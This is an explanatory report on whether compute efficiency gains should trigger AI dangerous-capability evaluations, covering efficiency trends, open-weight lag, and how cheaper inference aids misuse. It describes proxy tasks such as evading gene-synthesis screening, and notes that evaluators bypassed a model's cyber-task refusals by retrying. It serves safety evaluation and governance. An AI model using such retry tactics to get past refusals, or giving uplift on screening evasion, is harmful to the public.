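# Should Compute Efficiency Gains Alone Trigger New AI Safety Evaluations?

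## What is a compute efficiency gain, and what would it mean to test a model because of one?

A compute efficiency gain is any change that lets an AI model reach the same performance with less computation or money, during either training or use. Such gains come from better training methods, faster chips, and improvements to the software that runs finished models. The largest AI developers test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to give serious help with severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. These tests take time and expert labour, so nobody runs the full set on every model. Developers and regulators therefore need a trigger, meaning an event or measurement that obliges someone to carry out a test. A new, stronger model is an obvious trigger, but it is much less clear whether to test a model because it has become far cheaper, when it has not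 been shown to be more capable.

### Training compute and inference compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

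As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines put the total at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb.

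The rule works on larger models too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the training text at 33 trillion tokens. So:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

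That is about 51,000 A100s running for a week at peak speed, which no real training run sustains. The estimate leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even without that training, it is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Here the rule is about two operations per active parameter per token, because the computer no longer has to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V4-Pro that comes to 98 billion FLOP per token, or about 10¹⁴ for a thousand-token answer, which is a hundred-billionth of the training compute. Anyone who obtains the finished weights therefore avoids nearly all the computation needed to produce them. The rule undercounts for long inputs, because the model must also relate each new token to the text before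 it. DeepSeek reduced computation most for these long inputs. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

### Four kinds of efficiency gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the idea into a short formula. An investment of *i* dollars buys *H(i)* operations, where *H* stands for the price-performance of hardware. Those operations yield a performance *p*, which depends on how good the training algorithms are, *A*. Together:

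p = A(H(i))

When either function improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The same spending also buys higher performance, which is the performance effect. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021. Someone spending $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a better classifier, at least until accuracy neared its ceiling.

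Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something measured directly during training, such as the error in predicting text. Capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, are harder to measure and may appear abruptly as performance improves. This is a reason for caution when a developer calls a model trained with less compute "equal" to an older one based on benchmark scores.

The formula covers only training, but the compute needed to run a finished model also falls. Separating four cases helps in deciding what to test.

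A compute efficiency gain can mean reaching an old capability with less training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. A less clear recent case is GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-range version of a model family that OpenAI launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), Terra performs as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. But that is the price of using the model, and Terra could still have cost more to train than GPT-5.5.

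Much of the improvement in capability at the same training compute comes from what developers do after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024, they estimated that fine-tuning usually cost around 1% as much as the main run.

A model can become cheaper to serve without any change to its weights. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%. In *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum, edwinarbus attributed the cut to better serving software and described the result as "Same exact model—just cheaper." Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying, "Not quantized. Weights are the same."

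One way to do this is speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass instead of producing the tokens one by one. OpenAI says that improvements to its draft model raised GPT-5.6's token-generation efficiency by more than 15%, and that better low-level chip code cut serving costs by 20%.

Price is a poor gauge of gains like these, and a rule that reacted to prices would partly be reacting to competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version, by about 80% three weeks after launch. The two gains above would together lower costs by roughly 30%. Better load balancing, for which OpenAI gave no figure, may account for some of the rest, but Axios also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models, and OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, the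 top version.

**Altered weights.** Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, so it runs faster and uses less memory. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. All three produce a model that is cheaper to run but is, strictly, different from the one the developer tested.

| Kind of gain | Did the weights change? | Did peak capability change? | Did the price change? |
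|---|---|---|---|
| Old capability, less training compute | Yes, it is a new model | No, so far as tests can tell | Training costs less; use often does too |
| Higher capability, same training compute | Yes | Yes, it rose | Not for training; the price of use can go either way |
| Same weights, cheaper serving | No | No, for a given amount of inference compute | Falls if the provider passes the saving on |
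| Altered weights (quantization, pruning, distillation) | Yes | Usually level or lower than the original, but someone has to measure it | Falls |

Real releases combine these changes. DeepSeek-V4, for example, came with a new architecture, low-precision weights and a training stage that used distillation. Outsiders may be unable to tell cheaper serving from altered weights. Sanders said that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name, with one explicit exception, but customers have to trust the provider on this.

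### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes common evaluation practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 shows one such evaluation in detail.

A safety evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and what now stands in their way. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, is that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. The second, CB-2, is that the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop novel weapons.

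Evaluators then test the model on proxy tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic had Opus 5 plan the acquisition of a virus from end to end, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, one task was to design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, which 57 human specialists had also attempted.

The testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation. Anthropic ran the tasks on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on a version without its safety training, and reported the highest score. On the RNA task, the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a variant with stronger elicitation, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and a set of graded earlier attempts to learn from.

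So the result holds for a particular inference budget, which is how efficiency affects the test. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match elicitation to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, and notes that results may hold only for a limited time because techniques improve after release. Testers do not always meet that standard. In 2024 Anthropic conceded, on the page that records changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N. This technique, in which the tester samples many answers and keeps the best, gets cheaper as inference does.

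Evaluators then compare the scores with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on thresholds while designing the test, rather than argue about them after the results are in. Even when the marks are set in advance, the comparison takes judgement. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two virus-acquisition tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark for a notable score. It scored 0.59 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. It got DNA designs past at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, fewer than the 10 that would have raised even low concern.

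Finally, Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and kept the protections it already applied to the previous version. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. The automated scores alone gave little support for this, since Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5, the company's stronger model. But Opus 5 did worse in a trial that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none. Three runs are thin evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale.

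"A new evaluation" can mean very different amounts of work. For Opus 5, Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming (structured attempts by specialists to misuse the model) and trials with human participants, reasoning that the model did not push the capability frontier. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It doubts that full simulations with human novices are feasible for every model because they are so expensive. Rerunning an automated suite after an efficiency gain would therefore take much less work than repeating a human trial.

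### What "alone" means

An efficiency gain occurs alone when nobody has shown a rise in peak capability, the most a model can do under the best elicitation. Cases where the same training compute produces a more capable model are therefore not in dispute, because a rule that covers more capable models already covers them. Developers also watch for such gains before training. The Frontier Model Forum lists large algorithmic improvements, or "compute multipliers", among the signs that a planned training run may need assessment.

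If a new model was trained cheaply, or a model's weights were altered, "no rise shown" may only mean that no one has looked, and a light test would show whether there was a rise. If a model has only become cheaper to serve, its weights are identical, so the same test with the same token budget would return the same result, apart from random variation. A new test could teach the testers something only if they raised the token budget, or if they revised the threat model because more people can now afford the model.

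Rijo explains in *Explaining frontier model* (2026) that "frontier" can be a relative label for a model that matches or beats the best of its day, or it can refer to a compute figure. A model's danger depends on its absolute capability, so one that could help a novice produce a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

A trigger for testing also differs from a duty to add safeguards. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required comprehensive testing if a model was notably more capable on automated tests, by a factor of four or more in effective compute (performance restated as the training compute that a baseline model would have needed). Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains also required testing. Stronger protection was required only if Anthropic found that the model had reached a capability threshold,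 or might have. Heim and Koessler propose a similar division for regulators, with training compute as a first filter and capability evaluations to help decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same approach.

A developer can therefore want a test after a large efficiency gain without believing that cheap models are dangerous. If the gain is a false alarm, the developer has paid for an unneeded test. The harder case is when the test results are unchanged but many more people can now afford the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) prefers capability thresholds to compute as a guide to hazard, but acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. Capability scores don't include price, which affects how people could use the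 system.

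## How fast does efficiency improve, and how soon do other developers reach the same capabilities?

As the compute needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability falls, more developers can train one, and regulators have more developers to watch. Published estimates of how fast this requirement falls for language models range from about 1.6-fold to about 20-fold a year. At these rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's capabilities in nine months to five years. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, a shorter gap than even the fastest of these rates would suggest.

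### Why new capabilities start with the largest investors

The access and performance effects come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who were writing about training data rather than compute. They describe a learning method as a curve *f* that turns an amount of data *d* into performance. A more efficient method works as if the developer had more data than it really has:

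f_efficient(d) = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

Efficiency gains shift the curve of performance against compute. This one shift both reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance level, which is the access effect, and raises the performance developers can get from a given amount of compute, which is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues applied the idea to money spent on training compute, using the example of three developers: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large company can do so after one round of efficiency gains, the second company after two, and the individual after three. By then, the large company is well past X. Each improvement raises everyone's performance, so the order stays the same.

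Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the most expensive models and later in cheaper ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments could require capability evaluations for the largest training runs, and should use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. They note an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A biological design tool trained with that much compute could be dangerous even if no large investor had reached the same capability first.

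The simple version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. All three assumptions are false. Leaders widen their lead by raising their spending and keeping their methods secret. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Smaller actors can narrow the lead by renting a leader's model, downloading it if the leader publishes the weights, or stealing it.

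The lead can also shrink when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can take a novice through every step of making a known weapon, a better model adds little to that danger, and further efficiency gains only increase the number of people who can train such a model. Whether that is worse overall depends partly on defence. Tucker and colleagues point out that wider access also gives defenders better tools, for example to find and patch software flaws before release. Pilz and colleagues worry that biotechnology favours the attacker even when the defender has the stronger model.

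### How fast training gets cheaper

Most later work starts from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. With updated data, the interval is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

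Ho gives the wider interval in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, along with several newer estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, estimated about 6-fold a year, with results for different model families between 2-fold and 50-fold. A check based on models that matched an earlier capability with less compute than any model before them gave a central figure of 10-fold and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Also in 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3-fold, and Scher estimated 20-fold.

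The estimates are this far apart because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being informative after a few years, once most models do well on them. Researchers therefore have to fit trends to a handful of data points. Ho illustrates how this can go wrong with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

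The statistical approach also has a problem, because Ho's 2024 model treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho accepts the criticism and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but still guesses that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

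*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets a much lower figure, about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Half the weight goes to the compute needed to run models, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. Ho's guess is about the compute needed for training, so the two numbers need not agree.

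Distillation makes the training figures harder to interpret, because they usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute, but that 3% doesn't include training BERT. Distillation saves compute for followers, but it helps the leader much less, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities with the same compute as its largest run. It is therefore close to a pure access effect, meaning an efficiency gain that doesn't raise peak capability.

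### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates treat efficiency as a single number that applies to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for what the researchers couldn't test, the total was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

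They argue that most of the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it kept growing. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is less than chips improved over the same time.

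The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute doesn't depend on that extrapolation, and earlier work on speech models had found the same thing.

Patel and Han ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency improved by only 1.57-fold a year. Better data contributed 12-fold over the whole period and better recipes 3.7-fold. This partly supports Gundlach and colleagues, since progress again looks slow at small scale, but it also suggests that small developers can gain from cleaner data,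 which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text.

Efficiency gains are hard to write into a rule because they depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A rule such as "test again after a tenfold efficiency gain" would have no fixed meaning unless it specified the baseline method and the scale.

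### Prices fall faster than efficiency improves

The price of using a model has fallen faster than most of these rates. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Tadepalli reports declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Much of the fall in inference prices doesn't come from better algorithms. In a separate study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, to remove the effects of competition, and then adjusted for hardware costs, which fell about 1.3-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices still fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Developers can also reduce inference compute by using more compute in training, either to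 train a small model for longer than is efficient or to distill a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute requires 10 to 100 times more training compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 3-fold figures for training and inference match by coincidence, because the two rates measure different things and distillation explains most of the progress in inference.

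The cost of the same capability can fall sharply within months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the costs of pairs of models on cyberattack tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold drop may partly reflect differences in how the two companies price their models.

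### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose a capability takes *C* operations to train today and efficiency grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen to *C/gᵗ*. A developer with a fixed budget of *B* operations can train the model once the requirement has fallen to *B*, so the wait is:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

With *g* = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after about 4.2. For comparison, the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a little under 10²⁵. Other values of *g* change the answer a great deal:

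| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Gundlach and colleagues, very small models | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| 1.57 | Dwarkesh Podcast, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
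| 50 | Epoch AI, top of Ho's range | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The formula assumes a fixed budget of operations, but most developers budget in dollars, and a dollar buys more operations each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that gain at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with *g* = 3, it shortens the first wait from 2.1 years to 1.7. If a developer also doubles its spending every year, the wait falls to 1.1 years.

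The leader also benefits from these improvements. If it keeps using 10²⁶ FLOP per run, by the end of those 2.1 years it reaches the performance that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, gives a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a sixth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while the original GPT-4 scored 126. Merely matching GPT-4 would imply *g* of about 2.8, so V3's higher score suggests a faster rate. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scored V3 at 94.1, close to the 95.5 it gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model from May 2024. One pair of models can't settle the rate, especially since V3 became famous for its efficiency.

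In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, and a rental price also leaves out salaries and the up-front cost of buying a cluster. The full cost of developing V3 was therefore much higher. Copying it may cost closer to $5.6 million, because DeepSeek described its methods openly and other developers can skip many of the failed experiments.

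Scale-dependent gains would make the later part of the wait longer. As the compute required for a fixed capability falls, new methods are applied to smaller training runs, where those that work best at large scale save less. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 3 until the requirement falls to 10²⁵ FLOP, 2 from there to 10²⁴, and 1.3 below that. A developer with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could then reach the capability after 5.4 years, compared with 4.2 if *g* stayed at 3. With a budget of 10²³ FLOP, it would take about 14 years instead of 6.3.

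Scale dependence offers less protection than it seems to, because it mainly holds back individuals and university groups. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling already give large gains at 10²² FLOP, and a company like DeepSeek trains with hundreds of times more compute. Nobody knows at what scale the next important method will start to give large gains, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included too few models at widely different scales to test for scale dependence.

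### The lag of open-weight models

Most people who want a capability will never train a model for it, but they can wait for someone else to publish the weights, which has recently taken months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when no model was significantly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to 2025. The gap is six months if the open model must score higher than the one it is catching up with. Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

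Cyber capabilities show a similar or slightly longer delay. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open models may be somewhat better than they looked. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, on a different set of cyber tests.

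A short lag can still leave a large gap in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. This is an example of the performance effect. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same pattern, in which the best closed models keep making new tasks possible and open ones remain in "perpetual catch-up".

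Efficiency gains of 3-fold or even 10-fold a year can't explain lags this short. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, within the margin of error of the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Taken literally, these estimates imply an 11-fold reduction in compute in under six months, or about 170-fold a year. Some of that reduction probably reflects error in the GPT-5 estimate, and some may reflect tuning to public benchmarks. The rest is easier to understand as catching up than as invention, because a follower can distil from stronger models and adopt methods that already work elsewhere. It may therefore cover several years of measured progress in one step.

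Once a model's weights are public, a user needs only the hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than one such card has, but anyone can rent bigger machines by the hour.

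## Does cheaper inference make misuse easier?

Cheaper inference makes misuse easier when the price of running a model limits the attacker. A lower price lets an attacker with the same budget make more attempts or use more computation on each one. Price is the limit for some cyberattacks, because software can check each attempt and the attacker loses little when one fails. It matters much less for biological weapons, where the hard steps happen in a laboratory, and for covert propaganda, where getting readers' attention is harder than producing text.

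### More attempts for the same money

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at a harmful task each time it tries, and one attempt has no influence on the next. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on getting the most from a fixed inference budget, gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 10 attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 100 has a 63% chance. When the price of an attempt falls from $10 to $1, an attacker with $100 can make 100 attempts instead of 10.

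| Price per attempt | Attempts for $100 | Chance of success if *p* = 1% | Chance of success if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| $1 | 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| $0.10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

When the chance of success per attempt (*p*) is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by the number of attempts (*k*). A tenfold price cut therefore helps the attacker about as much as a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. For example, ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success.

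The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, recommends tracking this "cost per success". AISI's attempts at cyber tasks cost an average of about $10 each. At that price, a task with a 1% success rate would cost about $1,000 per success.

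The formula can overstate the success rate that money buys, because an average of 1% may combine easier tasks with impossible ones. If the model has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts succeed only 43% of the time, and no number of attempts raises that above 50%. The difficulty of real tasks usually varies more smoothly. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that the average failure rate then tends to shrink in proportion to *k*⁻ᵅ, where α depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If α were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the failure rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for a family of research models on 128 maths problems. The failure rate on any single problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average across all the problems fell much more slowly.

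Attempts stop being independent when the model keeps making the same mistake. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from AISI, let models submit one answer after another within a single run. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model was repeating itself rather than because it had run out of tokens.

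Starting over helps with some tasks. The researchers compared one long run with ten separate runs that had the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, using ten runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long run.

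The attacker also has to recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. Attackers can easily get this kind of feedback on code, since it either runs or fails, but not on a plan for a laboratory procedure.

In a live attack, failure may also alert the defender. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw), so reliability matters a great deal to people who buy and sell exploits. Attackers who can rehearse on a private copy of the target avoid most of this problem, because a failed rehearsal only uses up compute.

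Repeated attempts can also get past weak safeguards. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times.

### More computation per attempt

With more tokens per attempt, a model can reason for longer, use more tools and recover from its mistakes. In the March study, AISI raised the limit on a private set of cyber tasks from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only at the higher limit. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The testers had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

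McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to other fields in June 2026. They tested three versions each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 families, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, half of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The gains beyond the budgets that evaluators normally use varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain |
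|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

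The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens there. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual small budget. Longer runs didn't help, although the models did better when they could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best one.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed data from ten models on 71 short cyber tasks and found no such ceiling. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

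AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. If the price per token fell 20-fold, an attacker could move from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks without spending more or waiting for a better model. The tokens needed rise roughly in line with human working time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI has found this relationship only in cyber and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

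More tokens don't always make up for a weaker model. AISI reports that in its simulated attack on a company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. If V4-Pro lacks a skill that the next step requires, most of those 71 runs will stall at that step. By contrast, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

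The returns also shrink as runs get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but at the largest budgets each gained less from a tenfold increase than it would have from independent repeated attempts. At that point, an attacker would do better to start again than to continue the same run. Smaller models can hit diminishing returns much sooner. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.7 points when its reasoning budget rose from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, but only 3.6 points when it rose from 6,000 to 8,000.

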